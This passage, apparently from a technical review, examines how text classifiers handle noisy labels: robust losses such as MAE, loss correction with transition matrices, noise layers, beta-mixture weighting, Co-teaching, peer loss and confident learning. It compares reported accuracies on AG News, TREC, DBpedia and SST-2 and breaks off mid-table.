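The proof is short. Let R be the average loss of a classifier on clean labels. Under uniform noise it pays the loss for the true label with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise the loss for a wrong label chosen at random. The wrong labels together cost C minus the loss for the true one, so the average noisy loss is

(1 − ε)R + (ε/(K − 1))(C − R) = εC/(K − 1) + (1 − εK/(K − 1))R.

The noisy loss is the same linear function of the clean loss as before. When ε is below 1 − 1/K, the classifier with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss.

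For asymmetric noise, Ghosh and colleagues require diagonal dominance and two further conditions: the loss on any single label must not exceed C/(K − 1), and some classifier must achieve zero loss on the clean data. The zero-loss condition rules out ambiguous texts, which are the first to be misclassified under pair flipping. Ghosh and colleagues call this condition restrictive, though in their experiments these losses also remained robust where it probably did not hold.

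Mean absolute error (MAE) meets the constant-sum condition. If the network gives the labelled class a probability u, the loss is 2 − 2u, so the losses over all K possible labels always sum to 2K − 2. Cross-entropy, −log u, does not meet the condition. With four classes, its losses sum to 5.5 when the network gives each class 25%, but to 13.8 when it gives one class 97% and the others 1% each. Confident predictions therefore have a higher average loss when labels are random, so cross-entropy pushes the network to hedge or to fit the errors.

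An ideal learner predicts the same class whether it minimizes MAE or cross-entropy. MAE is lowest when all the probability goes to the most frequent label, and cross-entropy is lowest when the output matches the label frequencies, so the most frequent label ranks first under both. Patrini and colleagues argue that flexible models with enough data should withstand nearly any level of uniform noise, while even mild uniform noise can reduce simple models, such as linear classifiers, to something close to guessing. A noise-tolerant loss is therefore most useful when the data or the network is limited.

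Ghosh and colleagues compared the losses on several text datasets. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over six runs. Reuters newswire and RCV1 are collections of news stories.

| Dataset | Classes | Loss | No noise | 60% uniform | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | cross-entropy | 80.1 | 64.4 | 56.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | MAE | 78.9 | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| Reuters newswire | 46 | cross-entropy | 78.4 | 46.7 | 49.7 |
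| Reuters newswire | 46 | MAE | 80.8 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| RCV1 | 50 | cross-entropy | 91.3 | 79.1 | 74.2 |
| RCV1 | 50 | MAE | 87.3 | 86.4 | 85.9 |

MAE performed best in every noisy condition. The last two columns do not show which noise type is harder, because Ghosh and colleagues drew the asymmetric matrices at random, subject to diagonal dominance, and did not report the matrices' overall noise rate.

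On clean RCV1, MAE was four points worse than cross-entropy. The same property that makes MAE robust to wrong labels also slows its learning. When the network gives an example's labelled class probability u, the gradient on that class's score (the number the network converts into a probability) has size 1 − u under cross-entropy and 2u(1 − u) under MAE. At u = 1% these are 0.99 and 0.02. MAE therefore learns very little from an example whose label has a low probability, which helps if the label is wrong but slows learning if the text is merely difficult. When there are many classes, every label has a low probability at the start of training. With 50 equally probable classes, MAE's gradient is 25 times smaller than cross-entropy's, but with four it is half as large. MAE did better than cross-entropy on clean Reuters newswire, so it doesn't always do worse on clean data.

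Much of the later work aims to keep the noise tolerance while recovering the training speed. Generalised cross-entropy covers a range between cross-entropy and MAE. Zhou and colleagues dropped the constant-sum condition and required only that minimising the loss favour the label with the most weight. Their asymmetric losses (the name refers to the loss, not the noise) still depend on the correct label being the most frequent. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) still describes MAE as difficult to optimise, and *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general way to turn ordinary losses into constant-sum ones. In text classification, *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a constant-sum loss to texts that a large language model has relabelled, because some of the new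 labels are also wrong.

### Correcting the loss when the matrix is known

If the transition matrix is known, the training procedure can allow for it directly. Patrini and colleagues proved this for two corrections. Forward correction passes the network's predictions through the matrix before comparing them with the noisy label:

loss = −log Σⱼ T(j,i) p̂(j),

where i is the observed label and p̂(j) is the predicted probability of true class j. Suppose a football report carries the label Business under a 40% pair flip, and the network gives Sports 99% and Business 1%. Ordinary cross-entropy charges 4.6 for this. The corrected loss works out the chance of seeing the label Business as 0.4 × 99% plus 0.6 × 1%, or 40.2%, and charges 0.91. The network no longer has much reason to change a correct prediction.

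Backward correction multiplies the vector of losses by the inverse of T, so that the average corrected loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. With two classes and 40% uniform noise, the corrected loss for a "positive" label is three times the loss for positive minus twice the loss for negative. At 45% noise, the factors grow to 5.5 and 4.5. These large opposing terms make training unstable, and Patrini and colleagues suggest this as a reason forward correction usually did better.

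Both proofs require an invertible matrix. Under a pair flip with an even number of classes, as in AG News and TREC, the matrix has no inverse at exactly 50% noise. A text equally likely to be World or Business then has the same label distribution as one equally likely to be Sports or Sci/Tech, with 25% for each class. Above 50% the matrix is invertible again, so someone who knows it can recover the true classes, which is impossible from the data alone.

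Forward correction can depend heavily on knowing the true matrix of flip probabilities. Patrini and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They put similar classes in groups of five and flipped 60% of the labels in each class to the next class in its group. With the true matrix, forward correction reached 68.4% accuracy, close to the 68.8% it reached without noise. With an estimated matrix, it reached only 15.9%, below the 17.1% reached by ordinary cross-entropy.

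They estimated the matrix by training a network on the noisy labels, finding the image it most confidently assigned to each class, and reading off the probabilities it gave that image for every label. They blame the failure on high noise and having only 500 images per class, but more images would not have helped. At 60% pair flip, the images most likely to carry a given label belong to the class before it, so this method would reach the mirror-image solution with 40% noise even with a perfect estimate of the noisy probabilities.

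Estimation worked much better on film reviews with label error rates of 5% in one class and 40% in the other, where most labels in each class were still correct. An LSTM scored 71.4% with ordinary cross-entropy, 84.7% with the true noise matrix and 84.2% with the estimated one. A simpler network without the LSTM scored 58.1%, 80.9% and 73.0% respectively.

### A network that memorises the noise

The ideal learner averages out the errors. At the other extreme is a network that memorises them all. In their 2019 paper on networks trained with noisy labels, Chen and colleagues assume that such a network predicts class j for an example of true class i with probability T(i,j). They then calculate how often its prediction agrees with a test label that is itself noisy:

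- uniform flipping: (1 − ε)² + ε²/(K − 1)
- pair flip: (1 − ε)² + ε²

The first term covers cases where the prediction and the label are both correct, and the second covers cases where both are wrong in the same way. With four classes and 40% noise, agreement is 41.3% under uniform flipping and 52.0% under a pair flip. The pair flip looks easier here only because each class has one possible wrong label instead of three. On clean test labels, accuracy is 1 − ε for both. Chen and colleagues checked the formulas by training a deep image network on one half of a noisy CIFAR-10 and testing it on the other half, and the results were close to the formulas' values.

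The pair-flip formula gives the same value at 40% and 60% noise, as it must if the two noise levels are indistinguishable. The formula also explains why pair flips are harder to clean up. Suppose someone trains a model on half the data and keeps only the examples in the other half whose labels match the model's predictions. At 40% noise with four classes, 87% of the kept labels are correct under uniform flipping, but only 69% under a pair flip.

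Full memorisation thus removes the difference between noise types that appears when a network averages over similar texts. In the voting model, memorising corresponds to copying the label of a single neighbour, which is wrong with probability ε regardless of which class the flipped labels are changed to.

### Early stopping, pre-training and errors that depend on the text

Real text classifiers fall somewhere between the ideal learner and the memorising network, and the formulas can't be used to predict where. For clear-cut texts at 40% noise, the ideal learner is always right and the memorising network is right 60% of the time, whichever kind of flipping caused the errors. Longer training moves a network towards memorisation, which is why early stopping can matter more than the choice of loss. Pre-training slows this shift. In *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, Yuan and colleagues pair BERT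 with a bidirectional LSTM partly because BERT memorises wrong labels more slowly. A pre-trained network may also need fewer examples to recognise that two texts are similar, which would reduce random errors in the voting calculation.

The most serious omission is noise that depends on the text. According to *Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness* (2023), the theories behind conventional robust losses all assume that errors are independent of the individual example. Ghosh and colleagues do have a theorem for error rates that vary from text to text, but it requires each text's errors to be spread evenly over the wrong classes. If the best possible clean loss is ρ rather than zero, the theorem only bounds the clean loss after noisy training. With four classes and a maximum error rate of 60%, that loss can be up to five times ρ.

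Drory and colleagues tested label errors that were both directed and concentrated. They divided each class of images into clusters of similar examples and gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. With 20% of labels wrong, a network trained on handwritten digits fell to about 80% accuracy, compared with nearly 100% when the same share of errors was scattered at random. The transition matrix for the concentrated errors is a 20% pair flip, which the ideal learner should handle easily. But the corrupted clusters contained no correct labels, so the correct class could not be the most common label there. In practice, they suggest, this could happen if an annotator labeled every poodle a cat.

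## Accuracy of convolutional and recurrent networks as injected noise rises

In an early text study, Jindal and colleagues varied both the kind of noise and its rate. They trained a CNN on TREC, AG News, DBpedia and the SST-2 film reviews (about 77,000 training texts). They corrupted the validation labels in the same way as the training labels and used the noisy validation accuracy for early stopping. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of the CNN without any protection against noise.

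| Nominal noise rate | AG News, uniform | AG News, random-matrix | TREC, uniform | TREC, random-matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| 10% | 90.0 | 89.7 | 87.6 | 85.9 |
| 20% | 87.4 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| 30% | 84.6 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 74.0 |
| 40% | 80.0 | 76.0 | 67.3 | 68.4 |
| 50% | 75.4 | 65.1 | 57.4 | 53.5 |
| 60% | 68.8 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 48.2 |
| 70% | 59.9 | 38.1 | 42.8 | 31.5 |

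At 10% noise, accuracy falls by two or three points on AG News and five to seven on TREC. On SST-2, it falls from 87.3% without noise to 79.1% at 20% noise, 64.0% at 40% and 49.7% at 50%, which is no better than guessing because the labels then carry no information. On DBpedia, accuracy is 99.0% without noise. At a nominal 50% noise, it is still 89.6% under uniform noise and 86.1% under random-matrix noise. At 90%, it falls to 34.0% and 12.4% respectively, while guessing among the 14 classes would give 7.1%.

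### The two noise types at equal error rates

By the printed formula, uniform noise at a nominal 50% makes only 37.5% of the AG News labels wrong. Accuracy is ten points lower with random-matrix noise at the same nominal rate, but the real noise rates differ. The next table compares the two at the same real rate, using linear interpolation between the uniform results.

| Real noise rate | AG News, uniform | AG News, random-matrix | TREC, uniform | TREC, random-matrix |
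|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.1 | 89.7 | 86.8 | 85.9 |
| 20% | 85.5 | 86.1 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| 30% | 80.0 | 79.1 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| 40% | 73.2 | 76.0 | 59.4 | 68.4 |
| 50% | 62.9 | 65.1 | 46.3 | 53.5 |

The gap on AG News disappears. Random-matrix noise is slightly easier than uniform noise at four of the five rates, but the margins could easily be due to chance. On TREC it is up to nine points easier, which no theory predicts. The code may have introduced more uniform errors than the formula implies, or five runs on a test set of 500 questions may be too few. Jindal and colleagues report only averages, so the spread between runs is unknown. If the nominal rates on TREC were the actual rates, the two noise types would be within four points of each other up to 60%. Either way, these curves give no good evidence that random-matrix noise is harder for an unprotected CNN while fewer than half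 the labels are wrong.

Memorisation would explain this, since a network that memorises every label scores about 1 − ε, the share of correct labels, whatever the noise type. At nominal uniform rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, that share in TREC is 83.3%, 75.0%, 66.7% and 58.3%, and the CNN scored 83.6%, 75.9%, 67.3% and 57.4%. On AG News, the CNN scored seven to fourteen points above the share of correct labels at nominal rates of 30% and higher.

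DBpedia was the only dataset on which they tested uniform noise at real rates far above 50%. At real rates of 70% to 80%, accuracy is three to four points lower under random-matrix noise than under uniform noise, compared with 11 to 17 points lower at equal nominal rates. Even the smaller gap is uncertain, because these figures come from runs with a batch size of 512. With a batch size of 1,024, accuracy under uniform noise was 90.5% instead of 74.0% at a nominal 70%, then dropped to 68.1% at a nominal 75%. This 22-point fall looks more like the result of a change in settings between runs than an effect of the noise. These results also seem inconsistent with their conclusion that batch size makes little difference.

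### The noise layer

Jindal and colleagues' remedy is a noise layer, adapted from work on images. In *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels*, Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues (2014) put a transition matrix on top of an image classifier and trained the two together. But many combinations of network and matrix fit the noisy labels equally well. In the worst case the network learns the noise and the matrix stays at the identity, so removing the matrix changes nothing. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes the matrix away from the identity. They proved that the matrix with the smallest diagonal sum is the true one, provided that it and the network's own confusion matrix are diagonally dominant and together fit the noisy labels exactly. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network tolerated up to 30% noise, and one with the layer tolerated up to 70%.

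The version for text works as follows.

1. The CNN outputs a probability for each true class, written as a vector p̂.
2. The layer multiplies this vector by a K × K table of weights, Ψ, whose entries can be any numbers.
3. A softmax, which exponentiates the results and rescales them to add up to 1, turns them into predicted probabilities for the noisy labels.
4. Training lowers the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the noisy labels, plus a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights in Ψ (an L2 penalty).
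5. For testing, the layer comes off and the CNN's own output p̂ is the prediction.

The weight matrix Ψ starts as the identity matrix multiplied by the number of classes. For AG News, which has four classes, the diagonal entries are 4 and the rest are 0. If the CNN assigns probability 1 to Sports, the softmax gives that label e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or 94.8%, and each other label 1.7%. The layer therefore starts with a noise rate of about 5%. As the penalty shrinks the large diagonal weights, the modeled noise rate rises, which reduces the training pressure on the CNN to fit the label errors itself.

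The penalty does much of the work, as these accuracies under uniform noise show.

| Network | AG News, nominal 70% | TREC, nominal 40% |
|---|---|---|
| CNN alone | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| with layer, no penalty | 79.9 | 68.5 |
| with layer, weak penalty | 85.3 | 73.5 |
| with layer, stronger penalty (λ = 0.01) | 89.8 | 84.9 |

On TREC, the layer is nearly useless without a penalty, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues' argument predicts for a network that can absorb the noise itself.

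Jindal and colleagues also tested whether noise damages the CNN's internal representation of a text or only its final decision. They took the last layer's activations for AG News at 70% noise and trained a support vector machine on them with the true labels. It reached 79.2% accuracy on activations from the CNN trained without the noise layer and 89.4% on those from the CNN trained with it. The noise had therefore damaged the representation too, and training the final classifier on clean labels could not fully compensate.

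In another AG News test, where each class had a different error rate, the layer raised accuracy by about six points. After rescaling, its learned weights had a correlation of 0.988 with the injected matrix. A high correlation is expected, because any two matrices with large diagonals correlate strongly. Even the identity matrix, which contains no information about how errors are distributed among the classes, has a correlation of about 0.95 with the earlier 40% random-matrix example for AG News.

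### Where the noise layer fails

With the stronger penalty, the layer keeps accuracy on AG News at 89.8% under uniform noise at a nominal 70%, but at only 62.0% under random-matrix noise. On DBpedia at a nominal 90%, accuracy is 97.2% under uniform noise and 16.3% under random-matrix noise. Under random-matrix noise, accuracy falls suddenly, dropping on AG News from 90.8% at 50% noise to 76.6% at 60%.

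A likely reason is the loss of diagonal dominance. Random-matrix flipping can cause this above 50% noise, but uniform flipping cannot under the formula Jindal and colleagues use. If every split of the errors is equally likely, the expected share of classes that lose dominance can be calculated from the noise rate and the number of classes. This explanation is an inference, because Jindal and colleagues do not print the matrices they drew.

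| Benchmark | Random-matrix noise | Classes expected to lose dominance | Accuracy with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 50% | 0% | 90.8 |
| AG News | 60% | 33% | 76.6 |
| AG News | 70% | 92% | 62.0 |
| TREC | 50% | 0% | 70.9 |
| TREC | 60% | 6% | 65.2 |
| TREC | 70% | 53% | 33.4 |
| DBpedia | 70% | 2% | 98.7 |
| DBpedia | 80% | 39% | 97.7 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 88% | 38.6 |
| DBpedia | 90% | over 99% | 16.3 |

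Accuracy falls steeply at about the noise rates expected if the network simply learned each class's most common label, but accuracy with the layer is higher than this alone would allow. On DBpedia at 80% noise, a single wrong label should be more common than the correct one in about five of the 14 classes, yet accuracy is 97.7%. On AG News at 70% noise, a learner that always picked each class's most common label would be expected to get fewer than one text in ten right.

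The actual matrices may have been more even than the formula suggests. The layer may also benefit from fitting all the classes together. Suppose Business is the most common label on both sports and business stories. The layer fits the labels better if the CNN separates the two groups, and only one group can have the Business output. The sports stories may then get their own class, even though most of their labels are wrong. Training without the layer doesn't reward this separation in the same way, and a network trained like that scored 40.8% on DBpedia at 80% noise.

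DBpedia also gives the best evidence in the study that the type of noise matters, not just the amount. Uniform noise at a nominal 90% makes 83.6% of the labels wrong, close to the 85% in the random-matrix condition. With the layer, accuracy was 97.2% under uniform noise and 38.6% under random-matrix noise. The weaker penalty gave 89.0% under random-matrix noise, so at noise levels this high the result depends heavily on settings that nobody could tune without clean labels.

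### Starting from the true matrix

Jindal and colleagues also initialized Ψ with the matrix they had used to inject the errors, which often gave lower accuracy than the scaled identity. On AG News with 30% random-matrix noise, accuracy was 61.8% with the true matrix and 91.7% with the scaled identity. On TREC with no injected noise, the figures were 50.9% and 92.7%. They conclude that knowing the exact noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions.

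The TREC result without noise suggests another explanation. With no noise, the true matrix is the identity, so the two starting points differ only in scale, with 1 on the diagonal in one and 6 in the other. After the softmax, a 1 on the diagonal gives the correct label a probability of only e/(e + 5), or 35%, even if the CNN is certain, so the layer starts as if 65% of the labels were wrong. A softmax reproduces the flip probabilities only when given their logarithms, and its output is far too flat when given the probabilities themselves. In a separate test on DBpedia, Jindal and colleagues found that every scale other than K gave poor results, which fits this explanation.

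Scale can't be the only cause, because AG News reached 92.5% from the unscaled identity without noise. But the experiment is a poor test of whether knowing the matrix helps. In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' layer, which uses the probabilities directly without a second softmax, the true matrix did as well as the learned one. The flattening affects SST-2 less because it has only two classes. Starting from the true matrix gave the best result on SST-2 at 45% noise (74.0%, against 67.0% from the scaled identity), but not at 47% (52.0% against 61.5%).

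### Best and last accuracy

Garg and colleagues trained an LSTM and a CNN on TREC and AG News with random label errors. They recorded accuracy for the early-stopped model (best) and at the end of training (last), and each cell lists the two in that order.

| Noise rate | TREC, LSTM | TREC, CNN | AG News, LSTM | AG News, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.8 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| 10% | 88.0 / 87.4 | 88.8 / 87.4 | 91.9 / 90.2 | 90.9 / 88.2 |
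| 20% | 89.4 / 79.8 | 89.2 / 87.4 | 91.3 / 89.8 | 90.6 / 84.4 |
| 30% | 83.4 / 64.4 | 84.8 / 76.8 | 90.5 / 88.0 | 89.3 / 79.1 |
| 40% | 79.6 / 54.8 | 82.2 / 67.2 | 89.3 / 85.6 | 89.2 / 71.3 |
| 50% | 77.6 / 50.4 | 77.6 / 61.6 | 88.6 / 78.1 | 87.4 / 62.2 |

The LSTM's 24.8-point drop on TREC occurs at 40% noise. The paper's text puts it at 30%, but the table lists a best accuracy of 83.4% and a drop of 19.0 points at that level.

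Which network resists memorisation better depends on the dataset. By the end of training at 40% noise, the LSTM has lost much more accuracy than the CNN on TREC but much less on AG News. The TREC figures are also rough, since both networks have a slightly higher best accuracy there at 20% noise than at 10%, which can only be chance.

These results cast doubt on the baseline that Jindal and colleagues used. Their CNN had early stopping, yet on AG News it scored 89.1%, 85.5%, 80.0%, 73.2% and 62.9% at real uniform rates of 10% to 50%, always within two points of the *last* accuracy of Garg and colleagues' CNN. On TREC, it beat the other CNN's last accuracy by at most a fraction of a point. Early stopping seems to have helped very little, perhaps because the network had already fitted many wrong labels when its accuracy was first checked.

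The noise layer's gains would therefore look smaller against a network trained with early stopping. On AG News at an actual noise rate of 30%, the layer raised accuracy from 80.0% to 91.7%. Garg and colleagues' early-stopped CNN reached 89.3% at that rate with no noise handling, which reduces the layer's advantage from twelve points to about two. Part of the remaining gap comes from a slightly better network, since Jindal and colleagues' CNN was also 0.8 points ahead on clean labels. On TREC with 40% noise, the layer reached 83.1% under random-matrix noise, less than a point above the early-stopped CNN's 82.2%. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different optimisers and word vectors.

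### Weighting examples by their loss

Garg and colleagues' method combines a noise model with small-loss selection. It first trains the classifier in the ordinary way for 6 to 20 epochs, then fits a beta distribution (a flexible, possibly lopsided curve between 0 and 1) to each of the two clusters of losses. It uses this beta mixture to calculate the probability B(x) that each text x is correctly labelled.

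Training then continues with a second small network on top of the classifier. This network predicts the noisy label, and the classifier predicts the true one. The loss for a text with label y is

L = CE(noisy prediction, y) + β · B(x) · CE(classifier's prediction, y),

where CE is cross-entropy and β is a setting between 2 and 10. The first term lets the two networks together fit every label, including the wrong ones. The second ties the classifier to the labels that are probably right. With β = 4, a football report labelled Sports with B = 0.95 has a weight of 3.8 in the second term. If the report carries the label Business and has B = 0.1, the weight is 0.4. A "hard" version rounds B to 0 or 1, which makes the weights 4 and 0.

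The method is good at preventing accuracy loss late in training. For the LSTM on TREC with 40% noise, last accuracy rises from 54.8% to 82.4% with the soft version and to 79.4% with the hard one. The gains in best accuracy are much smaller. Averaged over the five noise rates, the hard version adds 3.7 points for the LSTM on TREC, 2.3 for the CNN on TREC, and 0.1 or less for both on AG News. In best accuracy, the hard version beats the baseline in 15 of 20 comparisons and the soft version in only 10, although Garg and colleagues write that their method almost always beats it. With the CNN at 40% noise, both versions do worse than the baseline on both datasets.

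The method is thus mostly a substitute for early stopping. Garg and colleagues recommend it for people who can't spare any texts for validation.

### Errors concentrated in certain texts

The results are very different when the errors depend on the words in a text. Garg and colleagues gave random labels to the AG News stories that mention the news agencies AP or Reuters. The table compares the LSTM's best accuracy with the 92.5% it reached on clean labels.

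| Texts with wrong labels | Noise rate | Best accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| mention AP | 7.8% | 82.8 | 9.7 |
| mention Reuters | 10.8% | 85.6 | 6.9 |
| mention either | 18.6% | 75.7 | 16.8 |
| chosen at random | 20% | 91.3 | 1.2 |

Roughly the same number of label errors lowers accuracy by 1.2 points when they are scattered and by 16.8 points when they all fall on AP and Reuters stories. The larger drop is close to the share of affected stories, as if the classifier got nearly every AP and Reuters story in the test set wrong. Drory and colleagues saw the same effect with clusters of images.

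Early stopping hardly matters here, because best and last accuracy differ by less than one point. A word such as "Reuters" is easy for the network to pick up on, so it learns the label errors about as early as the topics. The mixture weighting changes best accuracy by less than one point in either direction.

On TREC, Garg and colleagues concentrated the errors on questions with "How" or "What", or on the longest questions. At 40% noise, the LSTM's best accuracy was 76.0% with errors on "How" or "What" questions, 82.4% with errors on the longest questions, and 79.6% with scattered errors. The hard version of their method raised the first two figures to 79.0% and 87.4%. The contrast between concentrated and scattered errors is weaker than on AG News, partly because scattered errors already lower accuracy so much on TREC.

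### Why TREC loses more than AG News

At 50% random noise, the LSTM's final accuracy is 43 points below its clean accuracy on TREC and 14 points below on AG News. Early stopping reduces these drops to 16 and 4 points. It recovers more accuracy on TREC (27 points, compared with 10 on AG News), but the remaining drop there is still four times as large.

The most obvious difference between AG News and TREC is size. At 70% noise, AG News still has about 33,000 correctly labelled texts, more than six times the whole TREC training set, while TREC would have 1,500. In image experiments, Rolnick and colleagues found that accuracy soon levelled off once there were enough correct labels for the noise level, and that losing correct examples does more harm than adding wrong ones.

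Chen and colleagues describe three stages as a noisy training set grows. With very few examples, a network does not generalise. With more, it learns the patterns but can still fit every label, so it reproduces the noise and its accuracy is about 1 − ε. With enough data, it can no longer fit all the errors and fits the data best by predicting the majority label, which is usually correct. They illustrate this with a task with eight possible inputs and 25% wrong labels. Given one example of each input, the best-fitting classifier reproduces every label and is right 75% of the time. In their sample of 32, the correct label outnumbers the wrong one at every input, so the classifier is always right. Jindal and colleagues' CNN appears to be in the second stage on TREC and between the second and third on AG News.

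Theory also shows how size and noise trade off. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, bound the extra error caused by noisy labels. Apart from texts on which the noise has drowned out the correct class, the bound is proportional to

(1/κ) √(V/n),

where n is the number of training texts, V measures how flexible the classifier is, and κ is the strength of the remaining signal. For a clear-cut text, κ is simply the lead of the correct label over the most common wrong one. They also prove that no method trained only on the noisy labels can improve much on this in the worst case.

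For a fixed V, n noisy texts are equivalent to about nκ² clean ones by this measure. With 40% uniform noise, AG News has κ = 0.467, so its 110,000 texts are equivalent to about 24,000 clean ones. SST-2 has only two classes, which lowers κ to 0.2, so its 77,000 texts are equivalent to about 3,100. TREC's 5,000 are equivalent to about 1,350. The unprotected CNN's losses at a real rate of 40% rise as these numbers fall, from 19 points on AG News to 23 on SST-2 and 33 on TREC. Three datasets can't confirm a formula, but SST-2 shows that a large training set is not enough if the noise leaves little signal. A 40% pair flip would also reduce κ to 0.2 on AG News, making its texts equivalent to about 4,400 clean ones.

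The size of the validation set also affects early stopping. Garg and colleagues had 503 validation questions for TREC and 8,000 validation texts for AG News. With 40% noise, chance alone shifts measured accuracy by about two points on TREC and half a point on AG News. These measurements are precise enough for early stopping to avoid the 25-point collapse on TREC, but not to find the exact peak in accuracy.

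Whether noisy validation labels identify the right epoch also depends on the noise type. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, proved that the model with the best noisy accuracy is guaranteed to be the best in any given set only when the noise is uniform flipping below its dominance limit. When they chose a decision tree's depth using labels with a 42% pair flip, the tree was 18 points less accurate than the best one. Neural networks did much better. In 93% of their image experiments, stopping on noisy labels matched stopping on clean ones within the margin of error. The two diverged once the correct label was no longer the most likely one. Above 50% random-matrix noise, Jindal and colleagues' validation labels may therefore also have been misleading, which would add to the collapse in accuracy.

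Early stopping can also end training too soon. On a version of CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, Toner and Storkey got better results by training to the end than by stopping early, with all six loss functions they tried.

The two text benchmarks differ in more than size. TREC questions average 10 words and AG News texts 38, so each question contains fewer clues to its class. TREC also has more classes, of unequal size, and more doubtful labels before any noise is injected, and Garg and colleagues trained on it for more epochs. Training on a random sample of 5,000 AG News texts would have separated the effect of size from the effects of these other differences, but neither Garg and colleagues nor Jindal and colleagues report such a test.

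## Seven noise-handling methods under the same injected noise

The papers that introduced the noise layer and beta-mixture weighting each tested one approach against a network with no noise handling. Liu and colleagues ran seven methods on the same benchmarks, with the same types of injected noise at rates up to 60%. Two of the seven are the hard and soft versions of Garg and colleagues' beta-mixture method, with an LSTM. The other five are Co-teaching, Co-teaching+, JoCoR, peer loss and confident learning.

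### Two networks that select examples together

Co-teaching trains two networks of the same design from different random starting weights. For each batch of training examples:

1. Each network calculates its loss on every example.
2. Each network picks out a set share of the batch, the examples with the lowest losses.
3. Each network updates its weights on the examples that the other one picked.

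The share of each batch used for training starts at 100%, because networks fit correct labels first, and falls to 1 − ε over the first ten epochs. At 40% noise, a batch of 128 supplies all its examples at the start, about 102 after five epochs and 77 from the tenth epoch on. The two networks exchange their chosen examples because a network that trains on its own choices reinforces its own mistakes. Han and colleagues expect a second network with different weights to make different mistakes, which would weaken this effect.

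The method was given the true noise rate, and its accuracy depended heavily on the share of examples it dropped. On handwritten digits with a 45% pair flip, accuracy was 87.6% when that share equalled the noise rate, 97.9% when it was 1.25 times the noise rate, and 69.5% when it was 1.5 times the noise rate. The best setting would be hard to find without clean labels.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, showed that the two networks gradually come to make the same predictions, at which point the exchange no longer helps. Their method, Co-teaching+, first discards every example on which the networks predict the same class, then selects low-loss examples from the rest. On the paper's one text dataset, a seven-class news collection, Co-teaching+ did best under both uniform noise and a 45% pair flip.

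Discarding so many examples has a cost. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, found that on digits with 80% uniform noise Co-teaching+ reached only 58.9%, against 79.7% for plain Co-teaching. Their own method, JoCoR, pushes the networks towards agreement. Both networks share one loss for each example:

(1 − λ)(CE₁ + CE₂) + λ(KL(p₁‖p₂) + KL(p₂‖p₁)).

CE₁ and CE₂ are the two cross-entropies, the KL terms measure how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are, and λ sets the balance. Both networks then train on the examples with the lowest joint loss. This method assumes that two networks rarely agree on a wrong label. That is doubtful under a pair flip, where both repeatedly see the same wrong label. Wei and colleagues hardly tested that case. Their "40%" asymmetric noise affects half the classes, so only 20% of all labels are wrong.

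### Peer loss

Peer loss needs only one network and no noise rate. For each example, Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, draw two others at random and subtract the loss on a mismatched pair, made of the text x′ from one and the label y″ from the other:

ℓ(f(x), y) − α ℓ(f(x′), y″).

The subtracted term offsets the credit a classifier would get for matching labels by chance. With two classes, error rates e₁ and e₂, and α = 1, the expected peer loss on noisy labels is (1 − e₁ − e₂) times the expected peer loss on clean ones. The same classifier therefore minimises both if the two error rates sum to less than 100%. The factor is 0.2 when both rates are 40%, but it falls to −0.2 when both are 60%, so lowering the noisy loss then raises the clean one.

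The same algebra works for uniform flipping with K classes, where the factor is 1 − εK/(K − 1). Under a pair flip with more than two classes, no single factor links the noisy peer loss to the clean loss, because the noisy loss is 1 − ε times the peer loss for the true classes plus ε times the peer loss for the classes that follow them. Liu and Guo used uniform noise in their multi-class test on CIFAR-10, and peer loss beat cross-entropy by 1.1 points at 20% noise and 1.7 at 40%.

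### Confident learning

In confident learning, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) try to find the wrong labels and remove them before the final training.

1. Split the data into four parts, and predict class probabilities for each part with a network trained on the other three.
2. Set a threshold for each class: the average probability of that class among the texts that carry its label.
3. If a text's probability for some class reaches that class's threshold, count the text as truly belonging there. If several classes qualify, take the most probable.
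4. Tabulate the given labels against these presumed true classes. After rescaling, the table gives an estimate of the transition matrix.
5. Remove the texts whose label and presumed class differ, and train a new classifier on the rest.

With a 40% pair flip on AG News, a network that predicts the noisy probabilities perfectly gives a football report 60% for Sports and 40% for Business. Every threshold is 0.6 × 60% plus 0.4 × 40%, or 52%. A football report labeled Business passes the threshold for Sports but not for Business, so the method correctly removes it. At 60% noise the thresholds are still 52%, but the report now gets 40% for Sports and 60% for Business, so the method removes the correctly labeled reports and keeps the mislabeled ones.

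Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds every label error, even with somewhat inaccurate probabilities, provided each label is most likely to come from its own class. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy fell under rival methods as the errors concentrated on fewer classes, but held up under confident learning. Their most concentrated noise matrices had zeros in 60% of the off-diagonal cells, compared with 89% for a pair flip over ten classes.

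### Accuracy under uniform flipping and pair flips

The tables give test accuracy in per cent. Each noisy cell lists uniform flipping first and the pair flip second.

**TREC**

| Method | Clean | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 88.4 | 85.0 / 85.0 | 82.2 / 79.6 | 80.8 / 74.4 | 73.8 / 53.6 | 66.8 / 33.0 | 64.0 / 15.8 |
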